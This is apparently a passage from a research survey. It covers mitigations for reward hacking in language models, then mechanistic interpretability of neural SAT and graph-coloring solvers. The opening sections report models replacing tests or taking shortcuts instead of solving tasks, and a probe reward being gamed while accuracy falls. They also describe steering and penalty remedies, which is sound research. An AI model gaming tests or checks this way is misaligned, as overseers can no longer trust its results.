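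The table compares the discount with removing the shortcut direction from the hidden states while the model writes its training answers. It also includes models trained without the loophole. Wu and Tang measured shortcuts on test problems where the model could replace the tests, and measured solutions on problems where it could not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: shortcuts | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: shortcuts | Llama: solved |
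|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Loophole, direction removed | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Loophole, reward discounted | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The discount recovered most of the lost ability, but closing the loophole worked better on every measure. Wu and Tang did not test a judge, a trained probe or a penalty based on the true tests, so the study can't show whether the direction is better than other detectors.

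The paper is also unclear about where the score comes from. It says the score comes from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. But all answers in a group share the same prompt, so they would all have the same score, z would always be zero, and the discount would never apply. The scores presumably came from the answers instead, but the paper does not explain this.

### Steering and the reading of the prompt

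A developer can also steer a model after training, without changing its weights. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this with Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench, the benchmark whose tests contradict the task description. One of their methods, activation capping, changes a hidden state h only if it lies too far along a shortcut direction v of length one:

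h′ = h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

The formula leaves the state unchanged below the threshold τ and removes only the excess above it, so most of the model's reasoning is unaffected. Capping cut the shortcut rate from 27% to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. The best result came from adding a fixed vector to every hidden state during reasoning. Meek and colleagues had optimized this vector to make honest continuations more likely, using 108 examples of the model committing to a shortcut. The shortcut rate fell to 0%, and the share of ordinary problems solved rose from 75% to 82%.

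The output-only baseline, which added written rules against reward hacking to the prompt, worked almost as well, cutting the shortcut rate to 2%. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to lose their effect in very long tasks, where the model may lose track of early instructions. If so, steering would be more useful there, but their main comparison does not show such a decline.

Steering can also help show when a model settles on a shortcut. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, the UC San Diego thesis, found that steering only while the model read the prompt roughly halved cheating. Steering throughout cut it further, from 7.8% to 1.0%, with a similar loss of honest solutions. On the tasks where the model cheated most, however, steering on the prompt alone eliminated cheating, while steering throughout left 6.3%. Steering throughout still preserved more honest solutions on those tasks (50% against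 31.3%). These percentages are consistent with a subset of only 16 tasks, in which 6.3% is a single task.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* provides stronger evidence that how a model reads the prompt affects whether it takes shortcuts. It adds a training penalty that grows as the model's predictions for the prompt's words diverge from a reference model's, but leaves the model's answers free to change. On three tasks, this kept the shortcut rate below 3%, compared with up to 100% in ordinary training, and accuracy was as good or better. Moving the prompt's hidden states from one model to another could also transfer or reduce shortcut-taking. The penalty uses only predicted probabilities, so it needs no probe or examples of shortcuts.

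A prompt can affect shortcuts this much even when a probe on the hidden state at its end can predict almost nothing about them, as in the arithmetic experiment. Suppose that hidden state gives every problem a 30% chance of a shortcut, and random sampling determines which problems get one. A probe on the state would do no better than guessing, but changing the state to lower that chance to 5% would prevent most shortcuts.

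### Reading a probe or rewarding it

The main risk of training with any detector is that optimizing against it can make it uninformative. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) showed this in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, using Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A probe on a half-billion-parameter model predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.98. When they used the probe's score as the only reward, the score rose to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

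Multiplying the probe's score by the result of the exact check prevented this, because a wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the check alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without any further training, using the probe to choose the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. On Countdown, though, the exact check could find a correct answer whenever the 16 included one, with almost no computation.

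## Reverse-engineering a transformer that decides satisfiability

The probe on Countdown could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it didn't explain how the model found them, as a mechanistic interpretation must. So far, researchers have produced complete interpretations mainly for tiny models that do a single task. Palumbo and colleagues applied their four conditions for a valid interpretation to one such model, a transformer that decides whether a formula is satisfiable. Ordinary solvers do this without error, so any value in the interpretation must come from what it reveals about the model.

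### The model and its task

The formulas belong to 2-SAT, the version of SAT in which every clause has two parts, each a variable or its negation. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, x₀ to x₄. The model reads it as 41 tokens: one for each bracket, one for each part of a clause, and a colon at the end. It uses the hidden state at the colon to predict one more token, "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable. Palumbo and colleagues generated two million random formulas, half of them satisfiable, labeled them with the solver Z3, and trained the model on 60% of them. The model was 99.76% accurate on the rest.

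The network has two blocks. In each block, a mechanism called attention first moves information between tokens, and then a layer of 512 neurons processes the hidden state at each token separately. For each token, attention gives that token and the ones before it weights that add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the new hidden state.

### The first block collects clauses

In the first block, the second variable of each clause attends mostly to itself and the variable just before it, which together make up the clause. In the second block, attention goes mainly to these second variables. This suggests that the first block packs each clause into one hidden state and the second block reads the ten resulting states.

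Attention patterns on a few sample formulas could be misleading, so Palumbo and colleagues used the model's weights to calculate the minimum share of its attention that each of these tokens could give to its own clause in any formula. In every clause but the first, this minimum was more than half. In the first clause, the rest of the attention can only go to the opening bracket, which carries no information.

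### The second block tries every assignment

The scores for "s" (satisfiable) and "u" (unsatisfiable) are almost exact opposites, so the answer depends on the score for "s". Attention in the second block always lowers this score, by less than six units, and only the neurons can push it above zero. Of the 512 neurons, 477 have almost no effect on the score, and another is hardly ever active. The remaining 34 can only raise the score, each by more than 2.9 per unit of activation.

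Five variables allow 32 assignments. Palumbo and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron responds, on average, to formulas that a given assignment satisfies. Neuron 150 responds strongly to formulas satisfied by FTFTF, the assignment that makes x₁ and x₃ true and the others false. Neuron 10 responds to formulas satisfied by any of three assignments, TFFFF, TFTFF and TTFFF. The 34 neurons have overlapping sets of assignments, which together cover all 32. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the model answer "satisfiable", so the last step resembles a logical OR.

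In Python, the whole algorithm is short:

```
def satisfiable(tokens):
    clauses = [(tokens[4*i + 1], tokens[4*i + 2]) for i in range(10)]
    neurons = [any(satisfies(a, clauses) for a in tested[n])
               for n in range(34)]
    return any(neurons)
```

`tested[n]` is the set of assignments for neuron n. A single neuron can do such a test because an assignment satisfies a formula unless it makes both parts of some clause false. Palumbo and colleagues show that, with suitable weights, the neuron could start at a positive value and any clause that the assignment breaks would push it below zero, switching the neuron off.

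The simple description leaves out that some assignments lower a neuron's activation, so Palumbo and colleagues also fitted a decision tree with at most four outcomes to each neuron. According to its tree, neuron 150 is active if FTFTF satisfies the formula and TTFFF does not.

### One formula from start to finish

Take this formula, which differs in one clause from an example in the paper:

(¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₀ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₄)

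The first step turns the tokens into a list of ten clauses. The second tests the list against all 32 assignments. Three of them, with the neurons that the simple description assigns to them, are:

| Assignment | Clauses it breaks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| FTFTF | none | 150 |
| FTFTT | (x₂ ∨ ¬x₄) | 231 |
| TFTFF | (¬x₀ ∨ x₁), (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), (x₁ ∨ x₄) | 10, 416, 492 |

Each of the other 29 assignments also breaks at least one clause. Neuron 150 is therefore on, the other 33 are off, and the OR gives "satisfiable".

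In the paper's example, the eighth clause is (x₀ ∨ x₂) instead of (¬x₀ ∨ x₁). FTFTF makes both parts of that clause false, and no other assignment satisfies the formula either. All 34 neurons should now be off, and the answer is "unsatisfiable".

### Four conditions and their error rates

To test the interpretation, Palumbo and colleagues split the network into three components: the first block, the second block up to its neurons, and the output layer. The matching steps of the program parse the clauses, test the assignments and take the OR. For an input x, the conditions use this notation:

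- sᵢ is the network's hidden state after component i, and t(x) is its final answer.
- hᵢ is step i of the program, and pᵢ is the program's result after that step when it runs from the beginning.
- αᵢ and γᵢ are the two translators, from hidden states to the program's symbols and back.
- Rᵢ is the rest of the network after component i.

Each equation must hold for a random input with probability at least 1 − ε.

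| Condition | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(sᵢ) = pᵢ | The program, run from the beginning, reaches the network's intermediate result |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(sᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁)) | One step of the program, starting from the network's previous state, gives the network's next result |
| Prefix replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(pᵢ)) = t(x) | The answer stays the same when the program replaces all components up to i |
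| Component replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁)))) = t(x) | The answer stays the same when the program replaces component i alone |

α₂ converts the neuron activations into a list of 34 true or false values, where a value is true if the neuron's activation is above 0.5. γ₂ converts such a list back into activations, using 2 for true and 0 for false.

The table gives ε for each step, estimated on 80,000 formulas. Each value is an upper limit at 95% confidence, so it is above zero even when the match is perfect.

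| Step | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Neurons, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Neurons, simple description | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| Final answer, decision trees | 0.0128 | 0.0043 | 0.0128 | 0.0043 |
| Final answer, simple description | 0.0029 | 0.0043 | 0.0029 | 0.0043 |

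The parsing step recovered the right clauses in every test formula, counting (x₀ ∨ x₁) and (x₁ ∨ x₀) as the same clause. The order of the literals makes no logical difference, and the translator usually could not recover it from the hidden states.

Palumbo and colleagues also replaced 1% of the parsed clauses with random ones to show how errors add up from step to step. The errors in the later steps didn't change when they tested each step separately, because each one started from the network's own state. But when they ran the program from the beginning with the decision trees, the error in the final answer rose from 0.0128 to 0.0315.

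### Good answers from a poor description

The simple description predicts the neurons less accurately than the decision trees do, but it predicts the answers more accurately. The published lists of neurons suggest why. None of the decision trees switches a neuron on for TFTFF or TTTFT, so the program wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" when one of these is the only solution. The simple description covers all 32 assignments, so it is a correct solver.

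A correct solver disagrees with the model only when the model is wrong, which happens on about 0.24% of formulas. The 0.0029 is about what one would expect from that error rate. Any correct solver would match the model's answers equally well, whatever its method, so evidence that the model tries every assignment has to come from the neurons rather than from the close match.

The figure of 0.309 is the fraction of formulas for which the description gets at least one of the 34 neurons wrong. If errors were independent, each neuron would be wrong on only about 1% of formulas. But half the formulas are unsatisfiable, and for those the description predicts that every neuron is off. If nearly all the mismatches are among the satisfiable formulas, the description gets at least one neuron wrong on about 60% of them.

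The OR is also a simplification, since the last step is closer to a weighted vote. Neuron 10 has an average activation of only about 1.5 on formulas that TFFFF satisfies, so the model may sometimes need several moderately active neurons to reach "satisfiable". When γ₂ set active neurons' activations to 0.5 instead of 2, the model's answer changed on up to 13.5% of formulas with the simple description and 24.9% with the decision trees.

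*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) names the two standards involved. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it produces the model's outputs, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The simple description of the 2-SAT model has excellent behavioral faithfulness but only fair explanatory faithfulness.

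Whether an interpretation matches a model's internal steps also depends on how the translators work. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an earlier interpretation of a model that adds numbers modulo 113. One internal step matched on every test input when they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. It matched on no test inputs when they instead compared the numbers after rounding to one decimal place.

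A translator that is flexible enough can perform the algorithm's computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies causal abstraction, a related way to test interpretations by intervention. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a nonlinear translation can map any model perfectly onto any algorithm. Stricter translators reduce this problem but may still allow more than one interpretation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a tiny network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of the network reproduced its behavior perfectly, and each part had several valid interpretations.

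Another weakness of replacement tests is that they make the remaining components work under unusual conditions. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in language models, using circuits, which are subsets of a model's connections that supposedly carry out a task. The standard test replaces the signals on all other connections, for example with signals from a different prompt, and scores the circuit higher the less the output probabilities change. The paper compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found for four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the test favored the circuit that reproduced the model's behavior less well on new prompts.

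Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 such errors selected for this experiment, so replacing those signals had at least partly caused them. The tests of the 2-SAT model also change the conditions. γ₂ fixes the neurons' activations and replaces attention's contribution to the score with its average.

### What a solver would not have shown

The interpretation adds nothing for someone who only wants to know whether a formula is satisfiable. Z3 is more accurate than the model, and for a satisfiable formula it can also supply an assignment as a certificate, whereas the model gives only a letter.

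The interpretation could in principle supply the missing certificate. If neuron 150 is active, the assignment FTFTF is a good candidate, and checking it against ten clauses takes almost no work. Palumbo and colleagues did not try this, and testing all 32 possible assignments would be just as easy.

The main gain is learning the model's method, which differs from the one a programmer would choose. A programmer would use the fact that every 2-SAT clause is also an implication. For example, (x₀ ∨ x₃) means that if x₀ is false, x₃ must be true. In the formula traced above, x₁ must be true, since otherwise (x₁ ∨ x₄) and (x₁ ∨ ¬x₄) would require x₄ to be both true and false. It follows that x₀ is false, x₃ is true, and x₂ and x₄ are false. A program that follows such chains of implications can solve any 2-SAT formula in time proportional to its length.

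The number of assignments grows much faster. Ten variables allow 1,024 assignments, twice the number of neurons in the network's second block, and thirty allow over a billion. One neuron can respond to several assignments, so the exact limit is unclear, but a network that relies on this method would probably fail with a few more variables. This is an inference from the interpretation. Palumbo and colleagues did not test larger formulas, and a network trained on them might learn a different method.

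The 99.76% accuracy is not evidence of such a limit. But a developer could look for it without interpreting the network, by training the same architecture on larger formulas labeled by a solver and measuring its accuracy. For a model this small, that experiment would take much less work than the interpretation did. If accuracy fell, the interpretation would offer a reason and some idea of what to change.

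### Transformers that write out their search

A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of work before it answers. It can do more if it writes down intermediate steps and reads them back. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, studied this for 3-SAT, where clauses have three parts and no known method is fast on every formula. Their models wrote out a classic search procedure called DPLL, which repeats three steps:

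1. Guess a value for a variable.
2. Fill in every value that the clauses now force.
3. If some clause has become false, go back and change a guess.

Pan and colleagues first constructed a transformer by hand. They proved that seven layers are enough for formulas with up to p variables, whatever p is, although the network has to grow with p and may have to write up to p × 2ᵖ⁺¹ tokens. They then generated the model's weights with a tool that compiles programs into transformers. This model answered correctly on every test formula, up to 20 variables. The theoretical limit for 20 variables is about 42 million tokens, but the model never needed more than about 500.

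The researchers also trained ordinary transformers on 500,000 written searches, using formulas with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. On new formulas of the same sizes, the models were at least 99% accurate, even when the formulas came from a different random process. Some test formulas came in pairs that differed by a single token, one satisfiable and one not, so the models could hardly have relied on surface statistics. The whole written search was valid in 86% to 99% of cases. Accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training. The compiled model shows that suitable weights exist for up to 20 variables, but training on smaller formulas did not produce them.

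Here the model writes out its steps, so a program can check each one against the rules of DPLL without access to the hidden states. This is a large advantage over the 2-SAT model, whose steps researchers had to reconstruct from neurons. But checking the steps doesn't show how the network chose them, or why its choices get worse on larger formulas.

Later work found causes and partial remedies. One problem is the length of the text the model writes. In *PENCIL* (2025), a small transformer that wrote out its search was 99% accurate with six variables but only 50% accurate with ten, no better than guessing. Erasing finished branches of the search kept accuracy at 99% or 100%. At ten variables, the longest full search took 13,804 tokens, but the model could read only 2,048 at a time, so much of the failure may have been due to lack of room. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems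 through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos trained a standard transformer to guess and backtrack, and it solved 99% of random Sudoku puzzles. Sudoku grids are all the same size, so this result does not show that the model could solve larger problems.

In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found another cause. They used 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables. Ordinary software filled in forced values and reported broken clauses, so the transformer only had to choose the next guess or go back. Whether it should go back depends only on the current state of the search. To test whether the model followed this rule, Phua and colleagues collected pairs of searches that had reached the same state by different routes. The model chose the same action in only 71% of the pairs.

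Phua and colleagues then changed the attention so that the model could not read its earlier decisions, and trained this version on the same data. When the software also removed those decisions from the input, the changed model solved 93.4% of the formulas and the ordinary model solved 4.8%. With the full history left in the input, the ordinary model solved 16.5%. The changed model's rate fell to 28.9%, which they attribute to inputs longer than any in training.

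The pairs test reveals a fault in the model's method using only its inputs and outputs. It works because the researchers knew a rule that any good search must obey and could build inputs to test it. Where such a rule exists, the output-only baseline for interpretability should include this kind of test. Such a test could not have identified the 2-SAT model's method so easily, because a model that tries every assignment should give the same answers as one that follows implications.

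None of these transformers competes with a conventional solver. Simple rules with the same supporting software solved every formula in the study by Phua and colleagues. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) instead train language models to call a solver such as Z3, which improved the models' results on logic problems. The solver does the search, but the model still has to translate the problem into constraints, so the specification gap remains.

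## What graph networks learn when they solve SAT and coloring

The 2-SAT transformer tries every assignment, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. A graph network trained on formulas with at most 40 variables has solved some with 200, so it must work differently. Researchers have compared its method with several known algorithms. The network outputs only a yes or no, but its hidden states often contain a satisfying assignment, which makes them useful in practice.

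### Turning a formula into a graph

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) introduced NeuroSAT in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. It is a graph neural network, which computes a hidden state, or embedding, for each point of a graph. NeuroSAT's graph has a point for each clause and each literal (a variable or its negation). Edges join each clause to its literals and each variable to its negation. For example, the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) becomes four literal points and two clause points.

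All literals start with the same embedding of 128 numbers, and all clauses share another. The network then repeats two steps:

1. For each clause, it adds up messages computed from the embeddings of the clause's literals, and uses the sum to update the clause's embedding.
2. For each literal, it adds up messages from the clauses that contain it, and updates the literal's embedding using this sum and the embedding of its negation.

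In the example, b receives two messages in the first round and ¬b receives none. Later rounds bring information from more distant parts of the formula. The network uses the same weights to compute every message, so it can process a formula of any size for any number of rounds. At the end, it converts each literal's embedding into a vote and averages the votes to classify the formula as "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

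Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of random formulas with 10 to 40 variables, running it for 26 rounds on each formula. The formulas came in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differed only in whether one literal in one clause was negated, so simple statistics such as the number of clauses could not reveal which was which. The only training label was whether each formula was satisfiable. On new formulas with 40 variables, the network correctly classified 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones, or 85% overall.

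### Coloring as a formula

NeuroSAT can also work on coloring problems, once a program has translated them into formulas. With three colors, each vertex v (a point of the graph to be colored) gets three variables, rᵥ, gᵥ and bᵥ, for red, green and blue. A graph with n vertices and m edges needs three kinds of clause:

- (rᵥ ∨ gᵥ ∨ bᵥ) gives vertex v at least one color. This takes n clauses.
- (¬rᵥ ∨ ¬gᵥ), (¬rᵥ ∨ ¬bᵥ) and (¬gᵥ ∨ ¬bᵥ) stop v from having two colors. This takes 3n clauses.
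- (¬rᵤ ∨ ¬rᵥ), (¬gᵤ ∨ ¬gᵥ) and (¬bᵤ ∨ ¬bᵥ) stop the two ends of an edge from sharing a color. This takes 3m clauses.

The formula for three-coloring a graph with n vertices and m edges has n + 3n + 3m clauses. The complete graph with four vertices has all six possible edges, so its formula has 12 variables and 4 + 12 + 18 = 34 clauses. None of the 4,096 assignments satisfies it, because with only three colors two of the four vertices would have to match, and every two vertices share an edge. Removing one edge removes three clauses and allows the two vertices at its ends to have the same color. Six assignments satisfy the new formula.

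### The assignment behind a yes

When NeuroSAT runs on a satisfiable formula, nearly all the literals vote weakly for "unsatisfiable" at first. If the network gets the formula right, the votes suddenly switch to a confident "satisfiable". Selsam and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and saw that, at about the same time, the literals split into those that a satisfying assignment makes true and those it makes false.

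Plots of a few runs are only visual evidence, but here an exact check can test the interpretation. Selsam and colleagues used a standard clustering method to find the centers of the two groups, c₁ and c₂. They placed a variable's literal x in the first group and ¬x in the second if

‖x − c₁‖² + ‖¬x − c₂‖² < ‖x − c₂‖² + ‖¬x − c₁‖²

and did the reverse otherwise. Clustering doesn't show which group is the true one, so they tried both possibilities. For 70% of the satisfiable formulas, one of the two resulting assignments made every clause true. Forty variables allow about a trillion assignments, so two random guesses would almost never succeed.

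Decoding the embeddings makes the network's answers more useful because it gives the user assignments to check. Suppose a user gives the network 1,000 formulas, half of them satisfiable. At the accuracy above, it classifies about 385 as satisfiable, but 20 of these are not, and the user can't tell which from the output. Decoding produces about 350 satisfying assignments, each of which proves that its formula is satisfiable.

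The clusters also seem closely tied to the network's answer. In *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024) removed the voting step from a simplified NeuroSAT and still predicted satisfiability with 85% accuracy, using only how clearly the two clusters separated. This evidence is correlational, since the voting step could rely on something else that changes when the clusters form.

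Unsatisfiable formulas have no assignment to decode, so Selsam and colleagues trained another copy of the network on a set of formulas where each unsatisfiable one contained one of three small contradictions. It was 100% accurate, and the literals involved in the contradiction formed their own cluster 98% of the time. Knowing these literals could shorten the search for a proof. But Selsam and colleagues suspect that the network only memorized the three patterns, and we can't tell from its perfect score whether it did. A simple way to find out would be to test it on formulas with other contradictions, which doesn't require reading the embeddings.

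### Gradual repair and two older algorithms

Hůla and colleagues compare NeuroSAT with semidefinite relaxation, a method that replaces true and false with vectors that can change gradually. To see how it works, first let a and b be 1 or −1, and let t, also 1 or −1, stand for "true". The variable a is true if a = t. The clause (a ∨ b) then has the value

¼(1 + t·a) + ¼(1 + t·b) + ¼(1 − a·b)

which is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it is not. The relaxation turns t, a and b into vectors of length one and the products into inner products. A solver moves the vectors to make the total over all clauses as large as possible. It then rounds each variable to true if its vector points towards t and to false if it points away.

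On several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause, Hůla and colleagues calculated the same total from the network's embeddings after each round. The total rose as the network ran but stopped below the value a semidefinite solver reached. Part of the gap may arise because they had to estimate t by averaging the embeddings of true literals.

This evidence is also correlational, and it isn't specific to semidefinite relaxation, because many methods that gradually satisfy more clauses would raise the total. When Hůla and colleagues trained a network directly on a similar objective, it reached only about 73% accuracy. They acknowledge that the exact mechanism is still unknown.

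Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, tracked the number of unsatisfied clauses in related networks trained on satisfying assignments. The number fell quickly in the first rounds and slowly afterwards, as one would expect if the networks were gradually repairing an assignment. The networks sometimes got stuck, and different starting embeddings could lead to different solutions. A semidefinite relaxation has no poor local optima to get stuck in, so the networks must be doing something at least partly different.

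One of their experiments comes closer to causal evidence. They trained a version of NeuroSAT that works in several stages and passes only a true or false guess for each variable from one stage to the next, discarding the rest of the hidden state. It still solved about half of the satisfiable formulas with 100 variables, so for that version the current assignment is enough to continue the search. Since the researchers trained it to work this way, the result doesn't show that the original NeuroSAT searches this way too.

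Belief propagation, the other algorithm in the comparison, also passes messages between literals and clauses, and it estimates how often each variable is true among all the satisfying assignments. It resembles NeuroSAT mainly in structure, and nobody has shown that NeuroSAT's messages carry such estimates. The results also differ. Hůla and colleagues report that one run of belief propagation solved 42% of satisfiable random formulas with 40 variables, while their network solved 80%.

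Selsam and colleagues found a larger difference between NeuroSAT and survey propagation, a more advanced relative of belief propagation. On 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded coloring and three other graph problems, they decoded solutions from NeuroSAT for 85%, while survey propagation solved none. But the graphs averaged only ten vertices. Ten vertices can be assigned three colors in only 59,049 ways, so a computer could try them all.

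### The concept of support

In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) searched NeuroSAT for concepts that people use when they design SAT algorithms. The main one was support. A variable supports a clause if it alone makes the clause true. When a, b and c are all true, a supports (a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c), so changing a would make that clause false. A variable that supports no clause can be changed without making any true clause false.

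They ran NeuroSAT on random formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables and three literals per clause. Two directions accounted for about 98% of the variation in the embeddings. The sign of a literal's position along the first direction showed whether the literal was true, and its distance from zero tended to grow with the number of clauses its variable supported. In successful runs on dense formulas, which have many clauses per variable, 81% of variables that supported no clause lay within 1.5 units of zero, and 76% of those that supported one clause lay between 1.6 and 2.8 units away.

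The second figure fell in failed runs, to 60% when the final assignment was close to a solution and to 43% when it was far from one. Shoham and colleagues conclude that NeuroSAT needs the concept of support. But the evidence is correlational, and harder formulas could cause both the failures and the weaker pattern. One causal test would be to move a variable's embedding along the first direction and measure whether the network becomes more or less likely to change that variable's value.

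Shoham and colleagues did experiment on the input, using formulas with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses. They chose three variables, each of which has the same value in every satisfying assignment, and added one clause that ruled out those three values together. This made the formula unsatisfiable, and the embeddings of the three variables moved into the region for variables without support. When they instead chose three variables that could take other values, the embeddings showed no similar movement. The added clause clearly caused the change, but the network may have been reacting to a clause it couldn't satisfy, without representing which variables are fixed. They also judged the pattern by looking at about 100 plots.

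After the first round, the assignment in the embeddings matched a majority vote, in which each variable takes the value that satisfies more of its clauses. This follows largely from the network's design. All literals start out identical and all clauses have the same length, so the first round can only add information about how many clauses contain each literal.

Shoham and colleagues summarize NeuroSAT as a short algorithm that starts from the majority vote, works out each variable's support and then changes variables one at a time, favoring those with little support. They say the algorithm captures guiding principles of the network but is not an exact copy. It leaves largely unexplained the first 30 rounds, when the network changes tens of variables per round. They also did not test the algorithm against conditions like those Palumbo and colleagues used for the 2-SAT transformer.

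To show that the concepts can be taught, the researchers trained a network with 91% fewer weights to reproduce a compressed form of NeuroSAT's embeddings. In their detailed results, NeuroSAT solved 58% of the random formulas with 4.2 clauses per variable and the smaller network solved 23%, although they describe the smaller network's accuracy as identical.

### Was understanding needed for the gains?

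Hůla and colleagues used their comparisons to improve the network's results without retraining it. They ran the network several times with different random embeddings, because semidefinite solvers can start from random vectors. They also fixed variables step by step, an idea borrowed from belief propagation. They found that true literals from different formulas have similar embeddings, and so do false ones. After an unsuccessful run, they fixed the variables whose embeddings were close to the average for either true or false literals, simplified the formula and ran the network again. The table shows the share of satisfiable problems solved. The last two columns both allow up to 32 runs.

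| Problems | One run | 32 runs | 16 runs, then up to 16 more after fixing variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas, 40 variables | 80.0% | 89.1% | 94.3% |
| Latin squares, 8 × 8 | 56.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Latin squares, 9 × 9 | 47.5% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Logical circuits | 85.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Sudoku | 17.5% | 47.0% | 51.5% |

Repeated runs alone solved 59 of the 68 extra Sudoku puzzles. Random restarts are common in search algorithms, and the exact check identifies any run that succeeds. The theory was the reason for trying restarts here, but anyone could try them without it. Restarts still left many puzzles unsolved. If every puzzle had the same 17.5% chance of being solved in each run, 32 independent runs would solve nearly all of them, so the network must have almost no chance on many of the puzzles.

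Fixing variables did require reading the embeddings, because NeuroSAT's output contains nothing about individual variables. A developer can avoid this by training the network to output an assignment, which the solver used to label the training formulas normally finds anyway when a formula is satisfiable. In experiments by Mojžíšek and colleagues, decoding assignments from networks trained on yes/no labels solved 52% to 59% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables. Training on assignments solved 49% to 69%, depending on the architecture. The best version, trained only on satisfiable formulas and always towards the solution closest to the network's current guess, solved 76%.

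Such a network also gives a probability for each variable, so its output is enough to fix variables. Mojžíšek and colleagues fixed the most confident guesses, filled in the values these forced, and backtracked when they hit a contradiction. This raised the share of satisfiable 100-variable formulas solved from about 47% to 67%, but took extra computation.

Shoham and colleagues used the concept of support to modify WalkSAT, a classic algorithm that repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and changes one of its variables. Their version usually changes a variable that supports no clause, and otherwise one that supports a single clause. It reached a solution about 1.5 times as fast as ordinary WalkSAT, averaged over 40 formulas. An older variant already preferred variables without support and also beat ordinary WalkSAT, so studying NeuroSAT suggested an adjustment to a known idea.

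### Networks trained on coloring itself

There is little interpretability work on neural graph coloring, and its results are less encouraging. In *Graph Colouring Meets Deep Learning*, Lemos, Prates and colleagues (2019) trained a graph network to decide whether a graph can be colored with a given number of colors, without translating the problem into SAT. The training graphs had 40 to 60 vertices and came in pairs that differed by one edge, where only one graph in each pair could be colored with the given number of colors. The network reached 82% accuracy.

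Lemos and colleagues then took 1,024 graphs that the network had correctly called colorable and clustered each graph's vertex embeddings into as many groups as there were colors. Only three of the resulting colorings were valid. Less than 5% of the pairs of vertices within a group were neighbors when there were three colors, compared with about 30% when there were seven. Graphs that need more colors have more edges, so this share would rise even for random groups. For three-colorable graphs of this size, random groups would give very roughly 10%, which suggests that the embeddings contain some information about the colors.

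The network was more confident when the groups of vertices contained fewer neighboring pairs, with a correlation of −0.6. Lemos and colleagues infer that it groups vertices that could share a color and outputs yes when few enough conflicts remain. This evidence is correlational, and the user can still almost never check a yes.

In *Contrastive Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Graph Coloring* (2026), the training objective pulls the embeddings of same-colored vertices together and pushes those of neighboring vertices apart. The resulting clusters make the output easy to read, but finding them does not reveal how the network solves the problem, because the objective was designed to produce them.

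### Comparison with classical solvers

In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) compared graph networks with classical search methods on random problems. The graph networks included NeuroSAT and the later QuerySAT. They trained NeuroSAT without labels, which worked much better than supervised training. The classical methods included simulated annealing, which changes variables at random and accepts fewer harmful changes as it goes on, and focused Metropolis search, which is closer to WalkSAT. Focused Metropolis search picks a random variable from an unsatisfied clause and changes it, but only with a certain probability if the change would leave more clauses unsatisfied.

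The table gives the share of satisfiable formulas solved, for formulas with up to 256 variables, and the average running time on formulas with 1,024 variables. 4-SAT has four literals per clause.

| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | 3-SAT time | 4-SAT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 14.6 s | 24.9 s |
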